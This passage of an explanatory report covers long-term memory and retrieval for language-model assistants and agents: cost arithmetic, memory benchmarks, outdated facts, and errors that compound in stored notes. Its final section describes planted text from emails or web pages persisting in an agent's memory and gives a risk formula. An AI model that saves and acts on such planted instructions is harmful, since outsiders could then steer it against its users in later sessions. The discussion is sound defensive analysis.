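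If a guideline changes a drug's dose, a reader model's weights may favour the old dose while the retrieved page gives the new one. The leadership experiment by Lewis and colleagues showed that reader models can follow the retrieved text in such cases. With the same weights, their model gave newer answers when it retrieved from a newer copy of Wikipedia.

Language models often follow retrieved text even when it is wrong. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models questions, first without any passage and then with retrieved passages in which they had altered facts such as drug doses and Olympic records. When a model had been right on its own and the passage was wrong, it usually switched to the passage's answer. It was less likely to switch if the altered figure was far from the truth, and more likely if it had been unsure of its own answer.

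This behaviour partly protects against absurd errors, but it also makes large, real changes harder to communicate. If a safety review cuts a dose to a tenth, the new figure looks like a misprint to a model that learned the old one. A developer can prompt the reader model to rely only on the passages, as Liu and colleagues did. This is sensible for well-kept company documents but risky when anyone can write to the store.

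It isn't always obvious which source is right. One question used by Liu and colleagues was which football team Robert Griffin III plays for. The official answer is that he is a free agent, but the experiment's copy of Wikipedia, which came from a different date, listed him with the Baltimore Ravens. A model that followed the retrieved page would have been marked wrong.

Irrelevant passages can also make a model miss questions it could answer from its weights alone. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 2.3 points lower with the right passage in tenth place than with no passages at all, so it must have missed some such questions even though the prompt contained the answer.

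### What a long history costs

An application can avoid retrieval by resending the whole history with every call. Suppose each turn, a message and its reply, adds t tokens. The first call processes t tokens, the second 2t, and the nth n × t, so the total is

t × (1 + 2 + … + n) = t × n(n + 1)/2 ≈ t × n²/2

When each turn resends the whole history, doubling the number of turns makes the conversation cost about four times as much. After 200 turns of 1,000 tokens each, the history is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 20.1 million. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists that model's price as $10 per million input tokens, so the conversation would cost $201. Sending the same messages without the history would cost $2.

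Prompt caching lowers the price, but the cost of rereading still grows with the square of the number of turns. At the OpenAI rates described earlier, storing text in the cache costs 1.25 times the normal price, and each reuse costs a tenth of it. Storing the 200,000 tokens of new text would cost $2.50 and rereading the earlier turns would cost $19.90. The total of $22.40 is 89% less than the price without caching. After about 26 turns, the cumulative cost of rereading exceeds that of storing.

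A program could instead send only the new turn, the last 5,000 tokens of the conversation and five retrieved chunks of 300 tokens each. That is about 7,500 tokens per call, so 200 calls cost $15 without caching. Within a single working session, a cached full history therefore isn't much more expensive than retrieval, and it includes all the evidence.

The difference in cost becomes large once the cache expires. A user who returns every morning with one question about a 113,000-token history, the size in LongMemEval, pays $1.13 each time to send the full text, compared with 1.5 cents for five retrieved chunks. The cache works only when the start of the prompt matches an earlier one, so developers do better to put newly retrieved notes at the end, close to the request.

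Some remedies for context bloat also cost money. Reasoning makes a model less sensitive to where a passage appears in the context and better at weighing passages, but providers bill it as output, which costs five times as much as input for Claude Fable 5.

### Does a long window make retrieval unnecessary?

Two benchmarks dominate comparisons between memory systems and long contexts. LoCoMo contains ten conversations between pairs of invented people, each with several hundred turns over many sessions. Language models wrote the conversations, and human annotators corrected them. The nearly 2,000 questions cover single facts, facts from several sessions, dates, and general knowledge combined with the conversation. An adversarial category covers things that never came up.

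LongMemEval simulates conversations with a chat assistant. Each of its 500 questions comes with its own history of about 40 to 80 sessions, only a few of which contain the evidence. Some questions require facts from several sessions, some are about how much time passed between events, and some are about facts that the user later changed.

Fan and colleagues ran several systems on both benchmarks with the same two readers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the smaller Qwen-3.5-9B. StateMem is their own system, and A-Mem is a system that links related notes. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

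| System | LongMemEval, DeepSeek | LongMemEval, Qwen | LoCoMo, DeepSeek | LoCoMo, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 66.6 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 61.2 |
| StateMem | 65.6 | 58.0 | 59.2 | 56.6 |
| Mem0 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 46.2 | 48.1 |
| A-Mem | 51.0 | 52.0 | 27.9 | 26.6 |
| No memory | 5.6 | 6.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The full history beat A-Mem in all four columns and Mem0 in three. The exception was LongMemEval with the smaller reader, where Mem0 led by 1.6 points, or eight questions. This fits the evidence that smaller models perform worse on long inputs. Each figure comes from a single run, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Two other systems, LightMem and MemoryOS, scored at most 8% on LongMemEval, close to the score with no memory. A memory system that works should score far higher, so those two results may reflect the set-up more than the designs.

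The full history is a fair but imperfect baseline. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 88% of the 306 questions correctly when given only the evidence, and 66.6% of all 500 when given the full history. The two sets of questions differ, but a gap that large suggests an ideal retriever would still help considerably. Stronger readers probably lose less accuracy with the full history, judging by their results on lookup tests.

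Plain keyword search does not always do well. Fan and colleagues also built a benchmark of conversations in which facts change. On it, BM25 scored 14.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 14.9% for the full history and 17.7% for Mem0. Simple tools do much better on questions with stable, literal answers. In tests by Sen and colleagues, a capable agent using plain text search correctly answered up to 94% of questions about long chat histories.

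Companies have disagreed publicly about their results on LoCoMo. In 2025 Mem0 published a comparison in which its system beat Zep's. Zep replied that Mem0 had configured its product wrongly, and reported a much higher score. Mem0 then showed that Zep had counted correct answers from the adversarial category but left that category's questions out of the total. Zep lowered its score, though not below Mem0's. Letta, which grew out of MemGPT, later reported beating Mem0's published score with an agent that simply searched the conversations as files.

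In Mem0's own paper, a model with the whole conversation in its prompt was more accurate than any of the memory systems, though it was slower and used many times more tokens. The LoCoMo conversations fit easily into a modern context window, so the benchmark mostly measures how much accuracy a system gives up to save tokens. Scores also depend heavily on the answering model, the grader and the questions included. Fan and colleagues, who also included the adversarial questions, got a score for Mem0 well below the company's published one.

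A memory system saves money only if people ask enough questions. At Claude Fable 5's price, a question costs $1.13 without caching if the model reads a full LongMemEval history, and one cent if it reads 1,000 tokens of retrieved notes. But a model has to read the whole history at least once to write those notes. That also costs $1.13 if the same model does it, and more in practice, because every extraction call includes instructions and earlier messages. A cheaper model can write the notes but may miss facts.

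Retrieval may have a larger advantage on tasks that require action. In MemoryArena, an agent has to use what it learned in earlier sessions to complete later ones, and its score depends on finished tasks rather than answers to questions. Du reports that agents with an active memory completed more than 80% of the tasks, while agents that relied only on a long context completed about 45%. An agent's history consists largely of tool output and abandoned attempts, which could distract a model more than an orderly conversation does. The size of the gap may differ for other agents and tasks.

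If someone chats with a model every day, the history eventually outgrows the context window. At 40 exchanges a day and 500 tokens per exchange, it grows by 20,000 tokens a day and fills a million-token window in 50 days. After two years it reaches 14.6 million tokens, and a program has to choose which 7% or less to put in the prompt.

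## Can a store keep track of what is true now?

After two years of chats, some of an assistant's notes will describe a job the user has left or a plan they have cancelled. Such a note records a superseded fact, one that was true until a later fact replaced it. The store may also hold the later fact, but the search still has to return that one instead of the old one.

Suppose a store contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and a later entry, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". If someone asks which team the cyclist plays for now, the vectors of the two statements are about equally close to the question's vector, because both statements are about Sagan's team. Small differences unrelated to time decide which one ranks first.

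### Searching a store with several versions

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often this goes wrong. The test uses 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as players' teams, companies' owners and heads of government. They come from Wikidata, a public database, and have 2.1 versions each on average. A program turned every version into a sentence, saved the sentences in date order, and asked for each fact's current value. Murshed adjusted each method's settings on 424 of the facts and tested the method on the other 468.

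Cosine search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions and the current one first for 46.4%. BM25 ranked an outdated version first for 59.2%. Taking the two most similar statements and putting the newer one first raised the share of questions with the current version first from 46.4% to 92.5%. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, the share was 53.3%, because the current version was often not among the two.

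Reordering also leaves the old versions in the context. For 97.4% of the questions, the top five statements included both the current version and an outdated one. Murshed gave the five statements to two readers, Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, and the larger GLM-4.6. With no stored text at all, they answered 8.8% and 24.4% of the questions correctly, so most of their correct answers below depended on the store:

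| What the reader received | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6 | Qwen2.5-14B, years shown | GLM-4.6, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine search | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Cosine search, newer statement first | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Store in which new versions overwrite old ones | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.0% |

When the statements had no years, reordering them by date made the smaller model much less accurate, even though the current version now usually came first. When Murshed listed the same statements in reverse, reordering beat plain search by 13.9 points, so the model apparently tends to treat the last statement as the latest. Larger models can be more susceptible to conflicting evidence, according to ConflictBank, an earlier benchmark cited in *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026).

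Two of Murshed's methods returned the same first statement for all 468 questions and differed only in whether older versions could fill the other four results. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly without the old versions and 32.7% with them. A benchmark that checked only the first result would give both methods the same score.

Printing the year beside each statement removed almost all of these differences. That makes sense, because a reader given two undated sentences about Sagan's team can only use its weights to judge which is newer. A developer whose store has reliable dates can therefore fix much of the problem by including them in the prompt.

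Outdated text can do more damage than Murshed's averages suggest. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) reports that answers passed its test 75.8% of the time when the retrieved text was free of harmful outdated facts, and 6.0% of the time when it wasn't. If p is the share of questions for which a system retrieves such text, the expected pass rate is

(1 − p) × 75.8% + p × 6.0%

Mem0 retrieved harmful outdated text for 27% of the questions, for which the formula predicts 57%. A system built on Graphiti did so for 8%, for which it predicts 70%. The observed gap was 12 points, close to the predicted 13. This doesn't prove that the outdated text caused the failures, because the questions for which it was retrieved may be harder for other reasons.

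### When a fact changes many times

Dates help only if the search returns the latest version of a fact. Guo and Guo (2026) proved in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* that this becomes unlikely when a fact changes often, for any search that ignores the order of events, including BM25 and vector search over text without dates.

Suppose a log records that a service gained permission to write to a database, lost it, regained it, and so on for m events, with m an odd number. The search keeps b lines from the log. Its error rate is at least

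1/2 − b / (m − 1)

The argument goes as follows:

1. Take two logs that are identical except that the last two events have swapped places. One log ends with the service gaining permission and the other with the service losing it, so the correct answers are opposite.
2. If the wording gives no clue to the order, the search is as likely to keep any one grant as any other, and any one withdrawal as any other.
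3. There are (m − 1)/2 withdrawals and one more grant than that. The chance that the b lines include either of the last two events is therefore at most 2b/(m − 1).
4. If they include neither, the reader receives the same text for both logs and is wrong half the time on average. Half of 1 − 2b/(m − 1) is the bound.

With 101 events and five retrieved lines, the system is wrong at least 45% of the time. Dating the lines doesn't help, because the latest one usually isn't retrieved. A program that keeps only the last valid event for each permission avoids the problem, but it has to identify which events concern the same permission.

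### Recognising that two statements concern one fact

The access log identifies the service and the database by exact names, but ordinary language may describe Marcelo Ebrard as "Marcelo Ebrard" in a sentence about his serving as foreign minister and as "Ebrard" in a sentence about a new office a year later. Before a program can overwrite the old statement, it has to decide that both describe the same person's position. Database researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s under names such as record linkage and entity resolution.

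Memory systems often use a similarity threshold. If a new statement's vector is close enough to a stored one, the program treats the two as versions of one fact. Murshed tested this and several alternatives, first with full names in every statement and then with later mentions shortened wherever possible. The table shows how often a search of the resulting store ranked the current version first:

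| How the program matches a new statement to a stored fact | Full names | Shortened names |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Exact match with a list of names | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Closest spelling on a list of names | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| List of names and their short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| GLM-4.6 chooses among the four most similar statements | 84.6% | 45.9% |
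| Perfect matching | 97.9% | 82.7% |

The threshold method lost about 35 points when the names became shorter. Even perfect matching lost 15, because a question with the full name is less similar to a statement that contains only part of it. The other 20 points were lost to matching errors. With short names, the threshold method split 55% of the facts across several entries, and 98 of its entries mixed statements about different facts. A lower threshold would split fewer facts but mix more of them together.

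Other systems use very different thresholds. The best value in Murshed's test with full names was 0.60, far below the 0.92 that Rusu and colleagues chose for their memory graph. *MEMOIR* (2026) requires 0.85 and a sign of contradiction, such as a negation, and then asks a model about the pair with three different prompts. *MoM* (2026) requires only 0.55, but it also checks that the dates differ and asks a model whether the statements give different values. Cosine similarities depend on the embedding model, and the threshold does a different job in each system, so the numbers aren't directly comparable and a developer can't copy a value from one system to another.

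Using a language model for the matching did not solve the problem either. GLM-4.6 chose from four stored statements, which included the right one in 97% of cases with full names and 86% with short ones, but it often did not merge the statements. It had no list of names to consult, which the list-based methods had. Murshed tried only one prompt, so a better prompt or a stronger model might do well.

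Matching the question to the stored facts in the same way improved results further. When a program looked up names from both the statements and the question in the list, it ranked the current version first for 83.1% of questions where the statements used shortened names, or 91.2% if the list included short forms. These figures are optimistic because the list held only the people and organisations that the questions were about. The spelling method fell 11 points short of perfect matching with 468 names on the list, and 29 points short with 2,995. It also can't connect "VR46" with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi. Every question used the full name, but a real user might ask "and who does he play for now?"

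### Overwriting or marking as invalid

Once a program has matched a new statement to an old one, it can overwrite the old one or keep it and mark it as no longer true. With good matching, both methods ranked the current version first for 97.2% of Murshed's questions. Overwriting left 467 statements in the store, while marking left all 995. Marking takes more storage, but it lets the program undo a mistake, whereas a wrongly overwritten fact is lost.

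Keeping old facts also lets developers ask about the past. Using both kinds of date that Zep records, they can find out what an agent knew on Tuesday about Friday's deadline, or tell a fact that changed from one that was always wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) considers keeping this history worthwhile when an agent runs for weeks or months, when regulators require an audit trail, or when decisions depend on past conditions, such as the policy in force when someone signed a contract. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) describes a memory engine that, for similar reasons, never deletes a contradicted fact.

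Merging similar statements too readily destroys detail even when the facts haven't changed. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tested an early design that combined near-duplicate statements as it saved them. That design scored 0.13 on recalling dialogue, worse than plain retrieval. The final version keeps all distinct statements and retires one only when a later one contradicts it.

Overwriting relies on statements arriving in the order in which they became true. Murshed tested what happens when an old report arrives late, as it might if a user uploads last year's emails. The share of questions for which the store returned the current version first fell from 97.2% to 87.5% when this happened for a tenth of the facts, and to 48.6% when it happened for half. The reader gets no warning, because the store holds only the outdated statement. Overwriting only when the new statement has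 a later date fixes this, but it fails just as badly if the dates are wrong.

A system that marks old versions as outdated also has to use those marks when it searches. Murshed ran Graphiti, the component behind Zep, on 150 of the facts, and it marked 157 of the 179 outdated statements as invalid. But its default search ignored the marks and put the current version first for only 34.7% of the questions, compared with 46.0% for plain cosine search. When Murshed moved the valid statements to the top of the same results, the share rose to 83.3%, and Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

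Even clearly labelled old versions can mislead a reader. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a reader answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when given each fact's history in prose, and 72 when given separate dated versions.

Mem0 stopped updating old memories in 2026 and relies on search to rank the current fact above outdated ones. Murshed tested an open-source release that works this way. It added 857 memories from 329 statements without updating any, and it ranked the current value first for 48% of the questions, about as often as plain cosine search. Qwen2.5-14B answered 62.7% correctly using its results, compared with 72.0% using an older release that still updated memories. When names were shortened, the newer release did better, with 58.0% correct compared with 50.0%.

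The test doesn't suit Mem0 well, because the system is meant to store facts about a user. When GLM-4.6 followed the standard extraction prompt, it found nothing to save in 307 of the 329 statements. The newer release still held the current facts. When Murshed grouped its retrieved memories by person or organisation and kept the latest in each group, accuracy rose to 99.3%, though the clean dates in this test make that easy.

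Letting a model edit the store can work very well, but the model can also delete facts that are still true. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a method in which a model reviews the five stored statements closest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. The reader answered 98.0% of the questions correctly when GLM-4.6 was the editor and 86.7% when Qwen2.5-14B was. With Qwen, the search found no version of 13.3% of the facts. Qwen had deleted facts about people whom the new statement didn't mention.

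These results rest on 150 facts, simple template sentences and one reader. Other tests also show that memory systems update facts poorly. *Ground Truth First* reports that Mem0 scored 18.0 and Graphiti 7.0 on the single-step questions in a benchmark of changed facts. *Supersede* (2026) cites a much higher figure from OpenAI for ChatGPT, a 75.1% success rate at updating outdated context, up from 9.4% in 2024, but OpenAI has not released the test.

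### Changes that affect other facts

Replacing one statement isn't always enough. Suppose a user orders 10 packs of snacks a week and works out that a two-week school trip needs 20. Later they cut the order to 7 packs a week. A memory that replaces the 10 with a 7 may still contain the 20, although the trip now needs 14.

This example comes from StateMemBench, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues for what they call state tracking, which means answering from the facts that hold now, including facts that depend on a changed one. It has 234 invented conversations and 322 questions. The 190 short conversations have about 165 turns each, and the 44 long ones have about 600 and combine three problems. A program generates the events and computes the right answer before a language model writes the dialogue. The questions cover five kinds of failure:

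- In a status failure, a rule gives a new result but the system repeats the old one. A user puts large bonuses into a retirement account and leaves small ones in checking. After a small bonus, the system still suggests the retirement account.
- In a salience failure, the right value is present but another gets more attention. A research team wants its best model in the main table. One model now scores 0.695, but the team keeps mentioning another, which scores 0.448.
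- In a sequence failure, the system doesn't recalculate a result after one of its inputs changes, as with the snack packs.
- Compound failures combine several of these.
- Anti-trap questions have an earlier value that is still right, so a system that always prefers the latest mention gets them wrong.

Fan and colleagues' own system, StateMem, has a model extract facts from every turn and record which ones were derived from others. When a fact changes, ordinary code marks everything that depends on it for rechecking, and the answering model is told to recompute those values. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem answered 36.3% of the questions correctly. The next best method, a plain vector search, got 20.5% with the same model. With the smaller Qwen-3.5-9B, StateMem got 23.3%, about the same as the 22.4% for GraphRAG, which retrieves from a graph of the conversation.

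The recorded dependencies contributed little to this. Without the rechecking step, StateMem scored 37.3% with DeepSeek and 22.2% with Qwen, almost the same as with that step. Marking replaced facts made a larger difference, raising DeepSeek's score from 17.4% to 29.8%. The scores are also low partly because, apart from the anti-traps, Fan and colleagues kept only conversations in which a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave the outdated answer in at least three of five attempts. StateMem's lead may be smaller on real conversations, because its rules target the same mistakes that the benchmark's program uses to build its traps.

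Fan and colleagues also added a single prompt based on their approach, without the store of dependencies, to six existing memory and retrieval systems. This raised accuracy on 60 of the questions by 32 to 67 points. The model receives the system's retrieved notes and the whole conversation, lists every relevant change in order, and then answers under rules such as "later supersedes earlier". A control gave the model the same conversation but only a general instruction to summarize what was relevant. The prompt beat the control by 15 to 32 points, which Fan and colleagues attribute to its structure. The rest of the gain probably came from access to the full conversation and from writing a summary before answering.

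LightMem and MemoryOS, which had answered at most 5% of the questions correctly on their own, gained the most. For Mem0 with DeepSeek, accuracy rose from 28.3% to 56.7% with the control and to 71.7% with the structured prompt. On LongMemEval questions that combine several sessions, the structured prompt changed DeepSeek's accuracy by only −5 to +5 points relative to the control. The prompt also can't replace a store, because it needs the whole conversation in the context window, and even the longest conversations in StateMemBench have only about 15,000 tokens.

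The same kind of failure occurs without deliberate traps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 LongMemEval questions wrong with all the evidence in its prompt, and judge models from two companies attributed 16 of those errors to this kind of failure. In one case, a user had a 5-gallon and a 20-gallon fish tank, and had once mentioned looking after a 1-gallon tank for a friend's child. When asked how many tanks there were, including the child's, the model answered two instead of three.

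Nothing had replaced the small tank, so this was a failure to combine facts rather than to update one. Failures to combine facts seem to have been more common. The judge models put 10 of the 14 failures on multi-session questions in this category, but only 2 of the 8 on questions about changed facts. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Two people checked 12 failures, half of them chosen because the judge models had disagreed, and put fewer in this category than the models had.

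### Changes that nobody announces

People rarely list the consequences of their news. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The later message doesn't mention cycling, so searching for phrases like "no longer" or for a close match between the two messages won't reveal that the note about cycling is out of date.

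STALE has 400 such scenarios, hidden among unrelated chats in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the new message implies a different value for the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as with the broken leg. Each scenario comes with three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, one assumes that it does, and one is an ordinary request, such as for a commuting plan.

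The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. When the change concerned the same fact, Gemini answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of those that assumed the old fact. When the change affected a different fact, the figures were 69% and 14%. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Five memory systems using GPT-4o-mini scored between 5.1% and 17.8%. Only LightMem clearly beat the same model with the history in its prompt, which scored 8.7%. LightMem retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions but still got 56.1% of those wrong. The problem started when it saved the new message. The old note was among the three that LightMem compared with the message in 60.5% of cases, but it judged that only 3.3% of those old notes needed an update.

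Chao and colleagues built a system that reviews old notes more thoroughly as it saves new ones. If a user breaks a leg, it also looks at notes about routines that an injury could affect. A model marks each old note as current, outdated, replaced or uncertain, and the system answers using only the current ones. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 68.0%. It gained mostly on the direct questions and those that assumed the old fact was still true. On ordinary requests it scored 32% and 43%, below Gemini's 71% and 55%.

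Every scenario in STALE contains a change, so a system loses no points for discarding notes that are still true. Some of the expected conclusions are also doubtful. In one example, a user who had settled into life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The system is supposed to infer that they have moved away, though they might be on holiday. A small Gemini model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time.

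### What a database guarantees

Banks and airlines track changing facts with ordinary databases, which offer guarantees that a store of sentences lacks. A developer could keep teams in a table with a unique key made of the person and the kind of fact. The database would then reject a second row for Sagan's current team, so the program would have to replace the existing one.

Changes can also be atomic, so a group of them takes effect completely or not at all. If a program ends the Bora-Hansgrohe row and adds the TotalEnergies row in one step, no one can query the table and find two current teams or none. After a program saves a change, it normally gets the new value the next time it reads the table, although some databases spread over many machines relax this for speed.

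A vector database may offer some of these guarantees for its records, depending on the product and its settings. But if the memory program gives every new sentence a new identifier, the database won't detect a conflict between the two sentences about Sagan. A unique key helps only after an earlier step has matched "P. Sagan" to "Peter Sagan" and recognized that "rides for" and "plays for" describe the same kind of fact.

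Many facts also have several values at once. Murshed started with 5,839 facts, of which only 900 had exactly one value in every year. A key that allows only one value would be wrong for a person with two jobs.

Atomic changes matter when several programs write to one store. For example, a background process might read a note, spend ten seconds having a model rewrite it, and save the result. If the user corrects the note during those ten seconds, the rewritten version can erase the correction. A database can prevent this by rejecting a write if the note has changed since the process read it, but the memory program has to use that feature.

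The delay before a program writes a memory can be much longer than any delay in the database. *Supersede* notes that, according to Google's documentation, updates to Gemini's profile of a user can lag by days. A user who tells the assistant about a move on Monday may still get restaurant tips for the old city on Tuesday.

The choice of database can also affect a memory system in ways that are easy to miss. Murshed used a few simple statements to test six pairings of a Mem0 release with a vector store, and two failed. One returned only 2 of the 14 memories it held, and the other saved memories without recording whether it had added or updated them. Both still produced plausible benchmark scores.

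A database can also avoid the problem with the snack packs. A developer can store the weekly number once and have the database compute the two-week total on request, so the total is never out of date. This works only if someone has written down the formula.

Guo and Guo tested how much it helps when code applies such rules and a language model only interprets the text. Their logs show sources of different rank granting and withdrawing access, sometimes with expiry dates, and the task is to decide whether a service may act now. The latest entry doesn't always determine the answer, because a low-ranking source can't overrule a higher one. The tests come in pairs with opposite answers, so guessing scores 50%.

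Qwen2.5-14B scored 83% after 8 events when it read the full log, but 48%, about chance, after 256. It also fell to chance when it kept its own summary of who had access. It dropped entries it treated as inactive, and its final summary mentioned the service in question in only 8 of 80 logs. Given one line at a time, the same model correctly converted 35,743 of 35,744 lines into structured records. After 256 events, it answered 80% of the questions correctly when code applied the rules to those records, but about 59% when it had to apply the records to a table itself.

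Stronger models need this help only for longer logs. Gpt-oss-120b, a larger model that reasons before it answers, scored 95% when it read all 256 events. At 1,024 events, it scored 87% when it read the full log and 99% when it was given the current state instead, which took about a twentieth as many tokens.

Guo and Guo used artificial logs and knew every rule in advance. Given a description of the policy, a coding agent could also write the program that applies the rules, once Guo and Guo had fixed a gap in the record format. An assistant has no such policy for most of what a user tells it. For example, it has no rule for how long a broken leg prevents someone from cycling to work.

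## What happens when wrong text is stored?

A saved note can go out of date, but it can also be wrong from the start. Suppose a user with a peanut allergy mentions that their sister has outgrown hers, and a cooking assistant concludes that the user has outgrown theirs. If the mistake appears only in one reply, the user will probably correct it, and the next chat starts without it. If the assistant saves "User has outgrown peanut allergy", it can retrieve the note whenever the user asks about food. At two food requests a week, one mistake could affect about a hundred answers in a year. The assistant may also base new notes on it, such as a note that the user likes satay.

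### False conclusions saved as facts

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 memories that language models had written from long conversations. They compared each memory with the passages the model had cited as its source, then added up to 12 more passages from earlier in the conversation and compared again. About 60% of the memories that had first seemed unsupported had support elsewhere in the conversation, but 17% to 21% of all the memories still had none.

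A memory can lack support even when every part of it is true. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence of the move, the job and the link between them, and a model may have added the link without evidence. If each saved memory had an independent 20% chance of being unsupported, a store of ten would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of containing at least one unsupported memory.

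One remedy is to have another model check each memory before the program saves it. Liu and Zhao tested this on 391 of the memories, 313 supported and 78 unsupported. Qwen3-30B-A3B, checking against the cited passages, accepted 90.4% of the supported memories and 84.6% of the unsupported ones, which would have lowered the share of unsupported memories in the store only from 19.9% to 18.9%. When the model saw more of the history and checked each claim and relation separately, it still accepted 76.9% of the unsupported memories, and with only 78 of them the improvement could be chance. Some other models did better and some worse, but all accepted at least 59%. A stricter threshold would also discard more valid memories, and Liu and Zhao found that missing memories, like distorted ones, can make later answers worse.

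### Agents that copy their own past

Stored errors can spread further when an agent uses its past work as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that look up similar past tasks, and how they handled them, before starting a new one. One agent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. Each began with 100 to 180 examples, and most tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under four rules for saving new cases:

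| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every case | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Cases that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Cases that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, which they call experience following. This helps when the stored case is right, but the driving agent that saved everything ended up with nearly 12 times as many examples and a lower success rate than the one that saved nothing. To test whether stored errors were to blame, they retrieved the same driving cases but replaced the agent's outputs with correct ones, and performance improved immediately. For the agents that saved everything or relied on a model's approval,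 the gap between the original and corrected versions widened as they did more tasks.

The most successful rule for saving cases requires the right answer to every finished task, which an agent at work usually doesn't have. Using a language model's approval instead helped a great deal with hospital records but left the driving agent worse off than saving nothing. The effect of deleting cases also depended on the judge. When Xiong and colleagues removed cases that had led to poor results, accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7% with the right answers as the standard, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% with a language model as the judge.

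Removing a bad entry may not remove its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent could infer a false rule from its past runs, save it, and follow it in later runs, which it also saves. If someone deletes the rule, the agent may infer it again from those later runs.

In one set of experiments, an agent wrote guidance from its stored runs before each task, then either saved the guidance for later tasks or discarded it. On simulated household chores, Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7% of tasks when it discarded the guidance, 26.7% when it saved it, and 29.3% with no memory. Saving guidance lowered the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next's completion rate by only 3.3 points. Saved guidance clearly did harm here, but the comparison doesn't show that agents were inferring deleted errors again, because bad guidance also does harm each time the agent retrieves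 it.

### What rewriting does to a summary

A correct memory can also be lost when a model rewrites it. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), GPT-6 Luna kept updating a summary that included a note about a user's favourite skincare brand. In session 8, the note was 40% of the way through a 340-word text. By session 30, it was 93% of the way through 1,255 words. The summary then outgrew its word limit, and the software cut the excess from the end, including the note.

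An agent can also lose most of its notes in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes an agent whose notes had grown to 18,282 tokens when a model rewrote them in 122. Its accuracy on tasks in simulated apps fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached with no notes.

If each rewrite independently had a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would survive ten rewrites 60% of the time and fifty rewrites 8% of the time. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than linearly with the number of rewrites, because a mistake in one summary influences what goes into the next.

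Rewriting text can also change its meaning. In an invented example from *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), a customer returns defective headphones and asks for a refund. A faulty summary records that they want to keep the headphones and receive a replacement, so the support agent may open the wrong kind of ticket. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates a slower change, in which each summary makes a mild preference sound stronger until the agent acts against what the user wants.

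Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested whether rewriting stored lessons makes them worse even when the original material is correct. They had GPT-5.4 write lessons from the correct solutions to 19 grid puzzles it had already solved without memory. When it revised the lessons after each puzzle, it could solve only 10 of the 19 after ten rounds. When it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19 after 50 rounds. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the failures came from the way the model updated its lessons. The researchers found that models grouped unrelated puzzles together and left out the conditions under which a lesson applied.

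Newer models had the same problem when they managed their own notes. On a longer series of puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than having no notes.

Original records held up better than lessons distilled from them. On simulated shopping tasks, lessons from 8 past runs gave a success rate of 64%, but lessons from 128 runs gave 20%, the same as no memory. The unedited runs, however, remained useful. Extracting facts also loses detail. On questions about what the assistant had told the user, Rusu and colleagues' memory graph answered 60.7% correctly, compared with 91.1% for a plain search over the original messages.

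### Text planted by outsiders

Agents read emails, web pages and shared documents, some of which come from people who want to mislead them. Without a store, planted text usually affects only the session in which the agent reads it. If the agent saves the text automatically, it can return in later sessions. Xu and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks persisted this way.

They also give a formula for how the risk builds up. Let p be the chance that one interaction with outside content leaves planted text in the store where a later search could return it. The store stays clean through one interaction with probability 1 − p, and through N of them with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one planted entry is therefore

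1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose an assistant reads 20 emails a day, and one email in 10,000 leaves a planted entry in its memory. After a year it has read 7,300 emails, and the chance that at least one has left a planted entry is 52%.

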